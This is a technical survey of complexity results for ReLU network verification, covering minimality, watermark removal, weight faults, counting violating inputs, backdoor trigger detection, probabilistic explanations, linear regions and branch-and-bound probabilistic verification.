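A network is minimal if no network with fewer nodes computes the same function. A machine can show that a network is not minimal by guessing a smaller one and using an oracle to check that the two are equivalent. Wurm (2024) uses this argument to place minimality in $\Pi_2^p$, and lists completeness for that class as an open problem.

The smaller network need not be part of the original. For example, the network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=x$ needs both of its hidden nodes, because deleting either one changes the function. But if identity nodes are allowed, the network is not minimal, because a single output node can compute $x$ directly. Nodes can also be unnecessary only as a group. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, deleting one hidden node changes the function, but deleting both does not. Deciding whether some set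 of nodes can be deleted without changing the function also has an upper bound at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The machine guesses only which nodes to delete and keeps the remaining weights.

For minimality, by contrast, the machine has to guess new weights, which it can do in polynomial time only if they have polynomial bit-size. According to Wurm's 2026 paper, the $\Pi_2^p$ bound relies on an implicit assumption that they do, and removing this assumption is an open problem. Nobody has shown that whenever a smaller equivalent network exists, there is also a smaller equivalent network with weights of polynomial bit-size.

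Changing a network's shape can increase the number of bits its weights need. A deep network can compute the maximum of $n$ numbers using only the weights 0, 1 and −1, by nesting Bollig's network for two numbers. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) cites a lower bound of about $\sqrt n$ bits of precision for computing the same function with only two hidden layers and rational weights. This bound is polynomial, so the example does not refute the assumption.

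### Lower bounds for minimisation

We can again derive a simple lower bound, using the indicator $I_\varphi$ of a 3-CNF formula. If $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, $I_\varphi$ is constantly 0, and a network with one node besides the inputs can compute it. If $\varphi$ is satisfiable, $I_\varphi$ takes both values 0 and 1 and stays within $[0,1]$. A single linear or ReLU node can't compute it, because the node's output is either constant or unbounded. Deciding whether an equivalent network with at most $s$ nodes exists is therefore coNP-hard, even for $s=1$.

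*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) studies approximate rather than exact agreement. The task is to find the fewest hidden neurons that let a network with two hidden layers approximate a given target within a tolerance. The error is measured in an $L^p$ norm with finite $p$, which averages over the whole input space. Lee proves that the task is NP-hard for every fixed number $d$ of inputs, even $d=1$. The reduction maps unsatisfiable formulas to targets that need no hidden neurons and satisfiable ones to targets that need at least $d+2$. Because the minimum is zero in the unsatisfiable case, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum number of neurons within any factor unless P = NP.

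Neither result reaches the second level. The closest known $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem is minimum equivalent DNF, the problem of deciding whether a formula in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of "ands") has an equivalent one of at most a given size. A reduction from this problem has to rule out networks much smaller than any equivalent DNF formula. For example, "at least 5 of these 10 variables are true" needs 252 terms in disjunctive normal form, one for each choice of five variables. A network with two hidden nodes can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(S-4)-\mathrm{ReLU}(S-5)$, where $S$ is the sum of the ten 0/1 inputs.

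Myrisiotis (2026), in *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset*, avoids the bit-size problem by supplying the weights. An instance lists the available numbers, a maximum number of neurons and a target function. Each weight or bias in the new network uses up one of the listed numbers, and the designer is free to choose the connections. The complexity depends on what the network has to match:

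| Required match | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Two labelled examples | NP-complete |
| A Boolean circuit on all 0/1 inputs | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, even with four neurons |
| A ReLU network on all real inputs | in DP for any fixed number of neurons, DP-complete for three |
| A ReLU network within an error of 1 on the unit cube | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, even with one neuron |

The complexity in the third result is lower because, for a fixed number of neurons, a polynomial-size set of test inputs separates any two candidates that compute different functions. All candidates that match the target on these inputs therefore compute the same function. A network that matches the target everywhere exists if some candidate matches it on the test inputs (an NP condition) and no such candidate differs from it elsewhere (a coNP condition). The exact complexity is open if the permitted number of neurons grows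 with the instance.

This shortcut does not work for approximation, because many different functions can be close to the target. In the proof of the last result, the single neuron has no ReLU and all available numbers are equal, so the designer mainly chooses which inputs to connect. These connections encode a choice of sets, and the error stays within 1 on the whole cube only if the chosen sets cover every element.

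### Removing a watermark

An owner can watermark a network by training it to give secret answers on certain inputs, called keys. If a stolen copy gives the same answers, this is evidence of where it came from. Wurm asks whether a thief can remove such a watermark. Given a network $N$, an operating region $A$, keys outside $A$ and a size limit $s$, is there a network with at most $s$ nodes that agrees with $N$ everywhere on $A$ but answers at least one key differently?

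If the new weights have polynomial bit-size, this problem is in $\Sigma_2^p$, because a machine can guess the new network and check equivalence on $A$ with an oracle. Wurm conjectures that the problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete and suggests adapting the hardness proof for minimum equivalent DNF. He concludes that an equivalence checker alone cannot certify that a watermark is irremovable, because it can only reject one candidate at a time.

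All of the difficulty comes from the size limit. Linear inequalities describe $A$, so a key $\kappa$ outside $A$ violates at least one of them, say $a\cdot x\le b$. A new node $\mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot x-b)$ is 0 on $A$ and positive at $\kappa$. One extra node in each later hidden layer can carry this value forward, and adding a large multiple of it to the output changes the answer at $\kappa$ without affecting outputs on $A$. A thief who may add one node per hidden layer can therefore always succeed under this definition. A certificate of irremovability would protect the owner only against thieves who need a network of about the same size or smaller.

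### Why real-valued weights lead to polynomials

In a network of identity nodes with one input $x$, one hidden node $h=w_1x$ and the output $y=w_2h$, weights of 3 and 2 give $y=6x$, which is linear in the unknown $x$. If instead $x$ is fixed at 1 and the weights are unknown, then $y=w_1w_2$, and the condition $y=1$ describes a hyperbola. If both edges share one weight $w$, then $y=w^2$, and an output of 2 requires $w=\pm\sqrt2$, which is irrational. Longer chains produce products of more unknowns, so Sontag's theorem no longer applies.

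This difficulty arises only when an edge has both an unknown weight and an unknown incoming value, because the network then multiplies two unknowns. Unknown biases don't cause it, since a node only adds its bias. Deciding whether real-valued bias errors can lead to an unsafe output is in NP, and deciding whether a network can be repaired by changing only its biases is in $\Sigma_2^p$, both by the argument behind Wurm's membership lemma.

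### Small weight faults

Stored weights can change after training. Attackers or radiation can flip bits in memory, and analogue chips represent weights by physical quantities that vary from device to device. Bit flips leave each weight with a finite list of possible values, because a corrupted weight still has the same number format. If the network computes exactly, the corrupted weights can be part of an NP certificate. Analogue drift can be modelled by letting each weight range over a real interval.

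Wurm distinguishes a stored parameter from the edges that use it. A convolutional layer applies the same few parameters at every position of an image, so an error in one of them affects many edges. Each parameter has a nominal value and a tolerance, and linear constraints describe the allowed inputs and unsafe outputs. The question is whether some choice of parameter values within the tolerances and some allowed input produce an unsafe output.

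For identity networks with fixed weights, this question is in P, because the network computes an affine function and the question can be solved as a linear program. Wurm proves that it becomes $\exists\mathbb R$-complete when the weights may vary. Membership in $\exists\mathbb R$ follows from introducing one real unknown for each parameter and node value, so that each node contributes one polynomial equation.

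The hardness proof starts from a problem that Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth proved $\exists\mathbb R$-complete. Its unknowns $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_k$ lie in given subintervals of $[\tfrac12,2]$, and each constraint is either a sum $\xi_a+\xi_b=\xi_c$ or an inversion $\xi_a\xi_b=1$. After suitable rescaling, these constraints can express multiplication, because the identity $\frac1x-\frac1{x+1}=\frac1{x^2+x}$ gives squares and $2xy=(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2$ then gives products.

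The network has a single input, fixed at 1, and its parts correspond to the parts of the problem:

- **Unknowns.** For each $\xi_i$, an edge leads from the input to a node $v_i$. Its weight $p_i$ has the same interval as $\xi_i$, so $v_i=p_i$.
- **Sums.** The output constraints include $v_a+v_b=v_c$. No further nodes are necessary.
- **Inversions.** A new parameter $q$, with the interval of $\xi_b$, sits on two edges. One leads from $v_a$ to a node $m$, so $m=q\,v_a$. The other leads from the input to a node $o$, so $o=q$. The output constraints are $o=v_b$ and $m=1$, which together say that $v_av_b=1$.

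The inversion needs a shared parameter because output constraints apply to node values, not weights. The node $o$ turns the weight $q$ into a node value, so a constraint can force it to equal $v_b$. Edges with the fixed weight 1 carry the values of all the named nodes to the output layer.

For example, the constraints $\xi_1+\xi_1=\xi_2$ and $\xi_1\xi_2=1$ produce this network:

| Node | Incoming edge | Value |
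|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | from the input, weight $p_1$ | $p_1$ |
| $v_2$ | from the input, weight $p_2$ | $p_2$ |
| $o$ | from the input, weight $q$ | $q$ |
| $m$ | from $v_1$, weight $q$ | $q\,p_1$ |

The unsafe outputs are those with $2v_1=v_2$, $o=v_2$ and $m=1$. Together these equations give $2p_1^2=1$, so the only fault is $p_1=1/\sqrt2\approx0.7071$ with $p_2=q=\sqrt2\approx1.4142$.

### Why small tolerances do not help

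In the example, a fault exists if $p_1$ can vary between 0.70 and 0.71 but not if it can vary between 0.71 and 0.72. Short intervals shrink the search space, but the equations remain nonlinear.

The source problem stays $\exists\mathbb R$-complete when the intervals shrink like any fixed power of $1/k$. There are at most $k^3+k^2$ different constraints on $k$ unknowns, so the number $P$ of parameters grows no faster than $k^3$. For any constant $c$ chosen in advance, intervals of length about $k^{-(3c+1)}$ therefore keep every tolerance below $P^{-c}$ for large instances. With $c=2$ and a million parameters, this bound would be $10^{-12}$.

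All node values in the construction are positive, so replacing the identity nodes with ReLU nodes changes nothing. The difficulty comes from multiplying unknowns, not from the activation function. Wurm points out that training ReLU networks, which is also $\exists\mathbb R$-complete, involves the same kind of product. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies a different case, in which random noise is added to the weights beforehand, so the weights are fixed when verification begins.

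Wurm writes that the fault problem lies outside the polynomial hierarchy, but nobody has proved this. $\exists\mathbb R$ lies between NP and PSPACE, and neither $\exists\mathbb R\subseteq\Sigma_2^p$ nor $\Sigma_2^p\subseteq\exists\mathbb R$ has been proved. The weight-fault and backdoor-trigger problems may therefore both lie outside NP and coNP, but nobody knows whether either is harder than the other.

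### Proving that no fault is dangerous

A safety guarantee requires every output to be safe for all weights within their tolerances. Wurm proves that deciding whether this holds is $\forall\mathbb R$-complete for ReLU networks. Wurm writes each output equation of the previous construction as $\ell=0$ and adds two nodes that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\ell)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-\ell)=|\ell|$. The final output $h$ is the sum of these absolute values and is safe if $h>0$, so the network is safe for all permitted weights exactly when the equations have no solution.

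In the example, the weights $p_1=0.707$ and $p_2=q=1.414$ give $h\approx0.0003$. Every choice of rational weights gives a positive $h$, so no test with stored numbers would find a violation if the arithmetic were exact. The network is still unsafe because $h=0$ at the irrational solution. In both of Wurm's proofs, a fault is dangerous only if it satisfies certain equations exactly. The proofs do not establish the complexity of the problem when an output counts as unsafe only if it is unsafe by some margin.

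Wurm leaves the safety question for identity networks open because identity nodes can't compute absolute values. Squares appear to serve the same purpose, by a derivation from his construction. For the two example constraints, the expression

$$(2p_1-p_2)^2+(p_1p_2-1)^2=4p_1^2-6p_1p_2+p_2^2+p_1^2p_2^2+1$$

is zero exactly at a solution. An identity network can compute each term along a separate path from the input, with the parameters as weights and a final fixed weight for the coefficient. In general, every term has degree at most 4 and there are only polynomially many terms. The safety question would then be $\forall\mathbb R$-complete for identity networks too, although this proof uses the same parameter on many edges.

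Repair with real-valued weights combines both difficulties, because the new weights must work for every input. Wurm places it in $\exists\forall\mathbb R$ and conjectures that it is complete for that class. He notes that repair tools often search over continuous weights and round the result. The rounded network must be proved correct separately, because rounding can break a repair that was correct with the exact weights.

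### When each uncertain weight is on one edge

Wurm's hardness proof uses some parameters on two edges, and he lists the complexity without sharing parameters between edges as an open problem. The following derivation shows that the problem is in NP if each uncertain weight has its own interval and appears on only one edge.

Let an edge with weight $w\in[l,h]$ leave a node with value $y$, and let $t=wy$ be its contribution to the next node. If $y\ge0$, then

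$$l\,y\ \le\ t\ \le\ h\,y,$$

and if $y\le0$, the two inequalities are reversed. Conversely, any $t$ that satisfies them comes from a permitted weight, namely $t/y$, or any permitted weight if $y=0$. No other edge uses this weight, so no further condition applies. A certificate lists the sign of every input and node value along with the activation pattern, and the remaining constraints on the values $y$ and $t$ form a linear program. For ReLU networks, the problem is therefore NP-complete. This also covers a single uncertain weight on one edge, another case that Wurm leaves open.

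The problem is NP-hard even for identity networks with one layer. Let each input $x_i$ lie between −1 and 1 and represent a Boolean variable, with 1 for true and −1 for false. An output node computes $t_i=w_ix_i$ with a weight between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, so the constraint $t_i=\delta$ forces $x_i$ to be 1 or −1. A clause such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$" becomes $x_a-x_b+x_c\ge-1$, which fails only if all three literals are false. Unsafe outputs are reachable exactly when the formula is satisfiable, however small $\delta$ is. For identity networks, the fault question is in P with fixed weights, NP-complete with independent uncertain weights and $\exists\mathbb R$-complete with shared ones.

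### Mixed-integer encodings

Many verifiers use mixed-integer linear programs that treat the weights as constants. If the weights become unknowns, the programs contain products of variables. Deciding whether a mixed-integer linear program has a solution is in NP, so Wurm's theorem implies that no polynomial-time translation can remove these products in general, unless $\exists\mathbb R=\mathrm{NP}$. He recommends methods from polynomial optimisation, such as semidefinite relaxations and splitting the parameter intervals.

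The inequalities for $t$ give an exact encoding when no uncertain weight is shared, as in an ordinary fully connected network. Hidden ReLU nodes never have negative values, so the encoding needs one continuous variable per uncertain edge but no additional 0/1 variables for hidden nodes. An input needs a 0/1 variable for its sign only if it can take both positive and negative values, so pixel inputs don't need one.

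Wurm describes analogue accelerators, in which all weights vary at once, as exactly the setting of his theorem. But his proof keeps many weights exact and relies on edges sharing weights. If each device on a chip stores the weight of a single edge, the fault question is in NP. For convolutional layers, a verifier can use the linear encoding if it treats each use of a shared weight as varying independently. Any proof of safety it finds is valid, because the independent variations include all the shared ones. But it may report false alarms, in which a single stored weight would need two different values at once.

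## Counting violating inputs exactly

A verifier that finds one unsafe input doesn't show whether such inputs are rare or common. One standard property for the ACAS Xu networks requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate this property, and a yes-or-no verifier gives the same answer for all 34. Counting the unsafe inputs would distinguish the worst networks from the nearly correct ones. However, an exact counter would be powerful enough to decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including trigger detection.

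### Counts, rates and probabilities

Let $G$ be a finite set of allowed inputs, such as all 0/1 vectors or all 8-bit images of a given size. The violation count is the number of inputs in $G$ whose output breaks the specification, and the violation rate is this count divided by the size of $G$. For a probability distribution $D$ on the inputs, the violation probability is

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,N(x)\text{ breaks the specification}\,].$$

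If $D$ is uniform on $G$, this is the violation rate. If $D$ is uniform on a box of real inputs, it is the volume of the violating set divided by the volume of the box.

Counting the violating inputs on a grid is in #P, because each violating input can serve as its own certificate. Grid points have few digits and can be checked by running the network. Counting the activation patterns that certify reachability would give the wrong number, since many violating inputs can share one pattern.

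### Satisfying assignments as violating inputs

On 0/1 inputs, the CNF network $M_\varphi$ outputs the number of clauses of $\varphi$ that the input satisfies. If $\varphi$ has $m$ clauses and an output of $m$ or more is a violation, the violating inputs are exactly the satisfying assignments of $\varphi$. Counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-CNF formula is #P-complete, so counting the violating inputs is #P-complete too.

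For the formula "($a$ or $b$) and (not $a$ or $b$)", the violating inputs are (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the violation count is 2 and the violation rate is ½.

Counting can be hard even where finding a violation is easy. Without hidden layers, an output constraint on 0/1 inputs has the form $w\cdot x\le b$. One can find a solution, if any exists, by setting $x_i=1$ exactly where $w_i$ is negative and checking the inequality. Counting the solutions is the knapsack counting problem, which is #P-complete.

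### The claim of a bijection

Marzari and colleagues prove differently that the violation count is #P-complete. They reuse the 2017 reduction from 3-SAT to reachability and claim that it matches satisfying assignments with violating inputs one to one. Their proof restricts the inputs to 0 and 1 "for simplicity", and the claim is correct under that restriction. They add that a fine grid on an interval can replace the restriction, and that every input with the target output must still consist of zeros and ones. This is false for the same reason the 2017 reduction failed on real inputs.

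For example, the clause node for the single clause "$a$ or $b$ or $c$" outputs 1 whenever its three inputs add up to at least 1. Seven of the eight Boolean assignments satisfy the clause, but on the grid $\{0,\tfrac12,1\}$ the node outputs 1 for 23 of the 27 inputs. In the real unit cube, it outputs 1 for infinitely many inputs, which fill 5/6 of the volume.

A penalty restores the bijection, by a derivation from the CNF network. Let $d(t)$ again be the distance from $t$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and count an input as violating if

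$$M_\varphi(z)-\sum_a d(z_a)\ \ge\ m.$$

Since $M_\varphi$ never exceeds $m$, this requires $M_\varphi=m$ and a penalty of zero, so every coordinate is 0 or 1. The violating inputs are then exactly the satisfying assignments, both on any grid that contains 0 and 1 and over all real inputs. The theorem of Marzari and colleagues therefore holds for such grids, even though their argument fails there.

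Violating sets in trained networks rarely consist of isolated points. Because the output is continuous, if it exceeds its permitted maximum at a point inside the input region, it also does so throughout a small neighbourhood of that point. There are then infinitely many violating real inputs, so a useful answer must either count violations on a grid or measure their volume. Marzari and colleagues use a grid and argue that this loses nothing in practice, because computers store numbers with finitely many digits. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) instead treat the number of violations as a portion of the input space in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

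The choice affects the result. For the two-variable formula above, with each clause containing $b$ twice, the CNF network outputs 2 exactly when $z_b\ge\tfrac34$:

| Inputs | Violating | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0/1 vectors | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Multiples of ½ in the unit square | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| Multiples of 0.01 in the unit square | 2,626 of 10,201 | 25.7% |
| All real points in the unit square | infinitely many | 25% |

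If each clause contained $b$ only once, the network would output 2 only at $z_b=1$, and the violating area would be zero. The formula would still have the same two satisfying assignments, so the violating area of a plain CNF network does not determine the number of satisfying assignments.

### Volumes that encode a count

Steeper literals make the volume informative. Before each input enters the CNF network, pass it through

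$$h(t)=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{t-\frac12}{\eta}\right)-\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{t-\frac12}{\eta}-1\right),$$

which is 0 up to $t=\tfrac12$, rises to 1 within a distance of $\eta$, and stays there. Apart from a strip of width $\eta$ in each coordinate, every point of the unit cube now behaves like a Boolean assignment. Each assignment owns one of $2^n$ equal subcubes. If $\varphi$ has $k$ satisfying assignments, the violating volume $V$ therefore satisfies

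$$\left|\,V-\frac{k}{2^n}\,\right|\ \le\ n\eta .$$

With $\eta=2^{-n}/(4n)$, $2^nV$ is within ¼ of $k$, so rounding it gives the exact count. The weight $1/\eta$ has about $n$ binary digits, so the construction takes polynomial time. In the two-variable example, $\eta=1/32$ and the violating area is $\tfrac12-\tfrac34\eta=61/128$. Four times this is about 1.91, which rounds to 2. Without the steep literals, four times the area is 1, which is the wrong count.

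Computing the violation probability for uniform real inputs is #P-hard, even for networks with no hidden layer. This follows from Dyer and Frieze's 1988 proof that it is #P-hard to compute the volume of the part of a cube on one side of a hyperplane.

Computing exact volumes is not "#P-complete", because the problem is not in #P. A function in #P counts certificates of polynomial length, so its values are whole numbers with polynomially many digits. Volumes can be fractions, and multiplying by a common denominator does not always give a whole number that short. Lawrence showed in 1991 that the volume of a polytope with a short description by linear inequalities can need exponentially many digits. No algorithm can print such a volume in polynomial time, whether or not P = NP.

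### Are more than half of the inputs violating?

The yes-or-no version of counting is to decide whether the count exceeds a threshold. Deciding whether more than half of the 0/1 inputs violate a specification is in PP by definition. It is also PP-complete, but the hardness proof cannot start from 3-CNF formulas, because Akmal and Williams proved in 2021 that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether more than half of all assignments satisfy such a formula. The same problem is PP-complete for CNF formulas with no limit on clause length. The CNF network handles long clauses without changes, because it caps the sum of a clause's literal values at 1 however many literals there are.

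A program for the majority question can also find the exact count. To test whether the count $k$ exceeds a number $t$, we add a 0/1 input $s$ to the network. If $s=0$, the network behaves as before. If $s=1$, an input violates the specification exactly when its other $n$ bits, read as a binary number, are less than $2^n-t$. The new network has $k+2^n-t$ violating inputs out of $2^{n+1}$, which is more than half exactly when $k>t$. In the example with $k=2$, testing $t=1$ gives 5 violations out of 8, so the answer is yes, and testing $t=2$ gives 4 out of 8, so the answer is no. Bisection finds $k$ after about $n$ such tests.

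### Toda's theorem

Toda's theorem shows that a single call to a counting oracle is enough to decide any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so counting is at least as hard as every problem in it. This is surprising because a count has no quantifier alternations. The proof first turns quantifiers into questions about whether a number is odd or even, then combines those into one large count.

Random parity constraints can turn the question of whether a formula has a solution into the question of whether its number of solutions is odd. Each constraint requires the number of ones in a random subset of the variables to be odd, or to be even, and eliminates about half of the remaining solutions. If the formula has solutions, the right number of constraints leaves exactly one with a probability bounded away from zero, so the count is odd. If it has none, the count is always zero, which is even.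 Repeating the experiment with different numbers of constraints makes the chance of error tiny. Adding one dummy solution swaps "odd" and "even", which handles negation. Since "for all" can be written using "exists" and negation, the method can remove the quantifier blocks one after another. The result is a question of the form "for most random strings $r$, is the number of objects odd?"

The polynomial $g(x)=3x^4+4x^3$ gives a multiple of 4 when $x$ is even and one less than a multiple of 4 when $x$ is odd, as in $g(2)=80$ and $g(3)=351$. Applying $g$ repeatedly gives the same pattern for multiples of 16, then 256, and so on. Because the coefficients of $g$ are positive whole numbers, each result is again a count of suitable objects. Once the modulus is larger than the number of random strings, the algorithm adds the results for all strings. Each string with an odd number contributes −1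 to the remainder and every other string contributes 0, so the remainder of the total determines how many strings gave "odd".

An exact counter for violating 0/1 inputs could therefore decide trigger detection with one call on a network that encodes this whole construction. So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier can solve neither trigger detection nor exact counting.

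### A search in front of the count

Some problems combine a search with a probability threshold, such as deciding whether some trigger succeeds on at least 99 percent of images. This condition matches real backdoors better than Wurm's definition, which allows no misses. For finite input sets, an NP machine with a PP oracle can solve the problem by guessing a trigger and using the oracle to check whether its failure rate is small enough, so the problem is in $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$. This class contains the polynomial hierarchy, by Toda's theorem, and is contained in PSPACE.

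The standard complete problem for the class is E-MAJ-SAT. Given a Boolean function $\Phi(u,r)$, it asks whether some values of $u$ make $\Phi$ true for more than half of the values of $r$. To reduce it to trigger detection, we build a ReLU network that computes $\Phi$ on 0/1 inputs and outputs the target class when $\Phi$ is true, and we let the patch consist of the $u$-inputs. A trigger that works on more than half of all 0/1 images then exists exactly when the answer to E-MAJ-SAT is yes. Allowing the trigger to fail on some images therefore changes trigger detection from $\Sigma_2^p$-complete to $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete.

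Explanations of predictions behave in the same way. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set $S$ of features δ-relevant for a 0/1 input $x$ if

$$\Pr_y\,[\,f(y)=f(x)\mid y_S=x_S\,]\ \ge\ \delta,$$

where the features outside $S$ take independent, uniformly random values. They prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most $k$ features exists is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete for every $\delta$ with $\tfrac12\le\delta<1$. At $\delta=1$, the question becomes the search for a small sufficient reason, which is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Their theorem concerns Boolean functions, but it carries over to ReLU networks on 0/1 inputs, since such networks can compute any Boolean circuit.

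In the loan example, the network approves an application if feature 1 is present or features 2 and 3 agree. It approves three quarters of all 0/1 inputs, so at $\delta=0.75$ the empty set counts as an explanation for an approval. At $\delta=0.9$, the smallest explanation for the input (1, 1, 1) is feature 1 alone.

Adding a feature can also make a probabilistic explanation worse. For example, the function "not $x_1$, or $x_2$" is true for the input (1, 1). With no features fixed, it is true with probability ¾, but fixing $x_1=1$ lowers this to ½. Dropping features one at a time finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason because adding features to a sufficient reason never makes it worse. Probabilistic explanations lack this property, so the same method may not find a subset-minimal one.

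E-MAJ-SAT allows any choice of values for $u$, whereas an explanation only selects which features keep their existing values. In their hardness proof, Wäldchen and colleagues therefore give each $u_i$ a copy $v_i$, and the input to be explained sets every $u_i$ to 0 and every $v_i$ to 1. Keeping $u_i$ represents choosing 0, and keeping $v_i$ represents choosing 1. When $u$ and $v$ differ, an extra random bit reverses the value of $\Phi$ half of the time, so the result is true for exactly half of those inputs and only inputs with $u=v$ can affect the majority.

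For instance, let $\Phi$ be true exactly when its single variable $u$ is 1. Keeping $v=1$ leaves $u$ random. Half the time $u$ matches $v$ and the function is true. Otherwise the random bit decides, so the total probability is ¾. Keeping $u=0$ instead gives ¼. Further steps of the proof raise the threshold from ½ to $\delta$ and prevent other features from entering the explanation.

Wäldchen and colleagues argue that the PP part of the difficulty comes from probabilities extremely close to $\delta$, which rarely matter in practice. If every set is either δ-relevant or clearly not, random sampling can check a proposed set. Finding a small set is still hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the size of the smallest δ-relevant set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is any positive constant. For decision trees, counting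 the inputs that reach each leaf is easy, so the difficulty comes from the search alone. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) lists the problem as NP-hard for decision trees and $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-hard for neural networks.

### Counting linear regions

One way to compute the volume of violating inputs exactly is to go through the network's linear regions and add up the violating volume in each. The network is affine on each region, so the violating inputs there form a polytope. The amount of computation therefore depends on the number of regions, and counting them is itself #P-hard.

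Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in the literature, which can give different numbers for the same network. Their example is a network with six hidden nodes that computes $\max(-y,\min(0,-x))$:

| Name | What counts as one region | Regions in the example | Counting with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 | #P-complete |
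| Proper activation region | The same, if it has full dimension | 5 | #P-complete |
| Convex region | A piece in a smallest division into convex affine pieces | 4 | #P-complete |
| Open connected region | A largest open connected set on which the function is affine | 3 | #P-complete |
| Closed connected region | A largest closed connected set of full dimension on which the function is affine | 3 | #P-hard |
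| Affine region | A largest set of full dimension on which the function is affine, connected or not | 3 | #P-hard |

Membership in #P is open for the last two definitions. Several activation patterns can belong to one such region, so a pattern is not a unique certificate for it.

The hardness proof uses the number of cells into which a set of hyperplanes through the origin divides space, which Linial had shown to be #P-complete to compute. Stargalla and colleagues orient all the hyperplanes $w_i\cdot x=0$ so that some point lies on the positive side of each, then take the network $\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)$. No two cells give the same affine function, so under all six definitions the network has one region per cell. For example,

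$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_3)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_3)$$

has six regions, one for each way of ordering three different numbers. Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region takes only polynomial time, so here too counting is harder than deciding.

With three or more hidden layers, the number of open connected regions can encode the number of satisfying assignments. For a formula with $n$ variables and $k$ satisfying assignments, Stargalla and colleagues build a network that is zero except for a small pyramid around each satisfying assignment. Near such a point $z$, the output is

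$$\max\Big(0,\ \delta-\sum_i|x_i-z_i|\Big).$$

Each pyramid has $2^n$ faces, one for each combination of signs of the differences $x_i-z_i$, so the network has $1+k\,2^n$ open connected regions. An unsatisfiable formula gives one region and a satisfiable one gives at least $1+2^n$, so even approximating the number of regions within an exponential factor is NP-hard.

It follows from the same network's formula that the count $k$ can be recovered from a volume without rounding. The base of each pyramid is the set of points within $\ell_1$ distance $\delta$ of $z$, which has volume $(2\delta)^n/n!$. The inputs with positive output therefore fill a volume of exactly $k(2\delta)^n/n!$.

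For upper bounds, Stargalla and colleagues show that polynomial space is enough to count the regions under three of the six definitions.

### Exact counters

Marzari and colleagues turn any complete verifier into an exact counter. The counter uses the verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violating input and whether it contains a safe one. If it contains both, the counter halves the box and repeats the checks on each half. If all the inputs in the box are violating, it counts them all, and if all are safe, it counts none. On a small network with two input variables, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the method found that 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs, or 87.7 percent, were violating.

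The counter took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 nodes. With five or ten inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. It also timed out on every ACAS Xu network tried.

The counter has to keep splitting boxes wherever the boundary between safe and violating inputs runs at an angle to the boxes' sides, so the work grows rapidly with the number of input variables. With steps of 0.001, a slanted boundary passes through about a thousand grid cells for two variables and about $10^{12}$ for five.

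### Bounds that hold with certainty

Many users need only a guarantee that the violation probability is below some limit. The algorithm PV, from Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, computes a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$ on a probability and narrows the gap between them. It starts with the whole input space as one box and the bounds 0 and 1, then repeats these steps:

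1. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Bound the network's output on each of them with CROWN, a fast method that encloses the network between linear functions.
3. If the event whose probability is sought certainly happens on a box, add the box's probability to $\ell$. If it certainly does not happen, subtract the probability from $u$.
4. Split the remaining boxes along one input.

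The bounds are valid whenever the user stops the computation. The method needs the exact probability of every box, which is available for independent inputs and for Bayesian networks, among other distributions. It can also combine several probabilities, for example to check a common fairness criterion that requires the approval rate of a disadvantaged group to be at least 80 percent of the rate for an advantaged group. If the disadvantaged group's rate lies between 0.30 and 0.32 and the advantaged group's rate between 0.35 and 0.37, the ratio is at least $0.30/0.37\approx0.81$, and the criterion holds.

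Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge under suitable rules for choosing and splitting boxes, provided that the output has zero probability of lying exactly on the specification's boundary. A yes-or-no answer also requires the quantity to differ from its threshold. If the ratio above were exactly 0.8, PV could run forever. The splitting rule that worked best in their experiments does not meet the theorem's conditions, but they give a variant that does and performs about as well.

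Their experiments ran on a desktop computer without a graphics card. On a set of tiny fairness problems, with two or three inputs and one or two hidden nodes, PV took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for the earlier tool FairSquare, and solved four more problems within 15 minutes. On a robustness study of the ACAS Xu networks, PV averaged 21 seconds. The developers of SpaceScanner, another exact tool, had reported 33 minutes on faster hardware.

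Boetius and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from US census data on income, with one to eight inputs and networks of up to 10,000 nodes in one hidden layer. PV solved seven of its eight instances within an hour. The method handles large networks better than many inputs, and a simple calculation explains why. If the boundary is the diagonal $x_1+x_2=1$ in the unit square, then after $j$ halvings of each side, $2^j$ small squares remain undecided, with a total area of $2^{-j}$, so halving the gap between the bounds doubles the number of boxes. With $n$ inputs, halving the gap multiplies the number of boxes by about $2^{n-1}$, which is 16 for five inputs and 128 for eight.

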